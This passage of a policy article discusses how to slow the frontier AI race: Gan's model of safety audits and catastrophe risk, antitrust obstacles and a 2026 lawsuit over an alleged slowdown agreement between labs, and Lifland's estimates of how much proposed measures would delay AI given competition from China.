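The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much from speeding up, and the race continues unchanged. Audits might lead the labs to do more safety research, but an increase in capabilities research would offset part of the benefit. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, racing labs would also raise the share for capabilities research from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety research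 and a common rule, it would be 4%.

That calculation treats audits only as a source of extra safety research. It doesn't measure whether audits would catch a dangerous model before release or stop a lab from using one. The outside evaluators could also be useful later, since a limit on speed would need someone to check that labs obeyed it.

### Antitrust and agreements between labs

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer. An agreement between labs to slow down could look like such a restriction, even if they made it for safety. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's lab), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development.

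Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs say paid subscribers may have been harmed. An allegation doesn't show that the companies made an agreement, and several labs can decide separately to slow down.

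AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the push "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

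Labs may not need a broad antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety agreements from harmful ones. One contributor, Gan, notes that the Department of Justice judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting by weighing their effects. Gan argues for treating safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output.

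The distinction is sensible but imperfect, because a limit on research also delays products that customers are waiting for. If Congress set the limit, the labs would only have to obey it, not agree on anything with one another, and their challengers would have a say in the terms.

### Challengers beyond the reach of an American rule

A law that bound every American lab would still leave foreign challengers free to race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The project favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. Research and development would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

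Lifland also estimates how much the measures in Amodei's November essay would delay AI. The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

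By one estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, Anthropic could lose its commercial lead through a delay that may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

Gan's model doesn't include foreign labs, but one of its scenarios suggests how they might affect a domestic rule. If the threat from abroad meant that American labs could finish at most a year later, the best common rule would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 30. The probability of catastrophe would be 47%, much lower than 75% but still far above 6%.

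Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, American labs might be able to use much of their lead over China to do it, although Amodei himself estimates that the lead is seldom more than a year. If it takes much longer, they would fall behind before they finished, unless China slowed down too.
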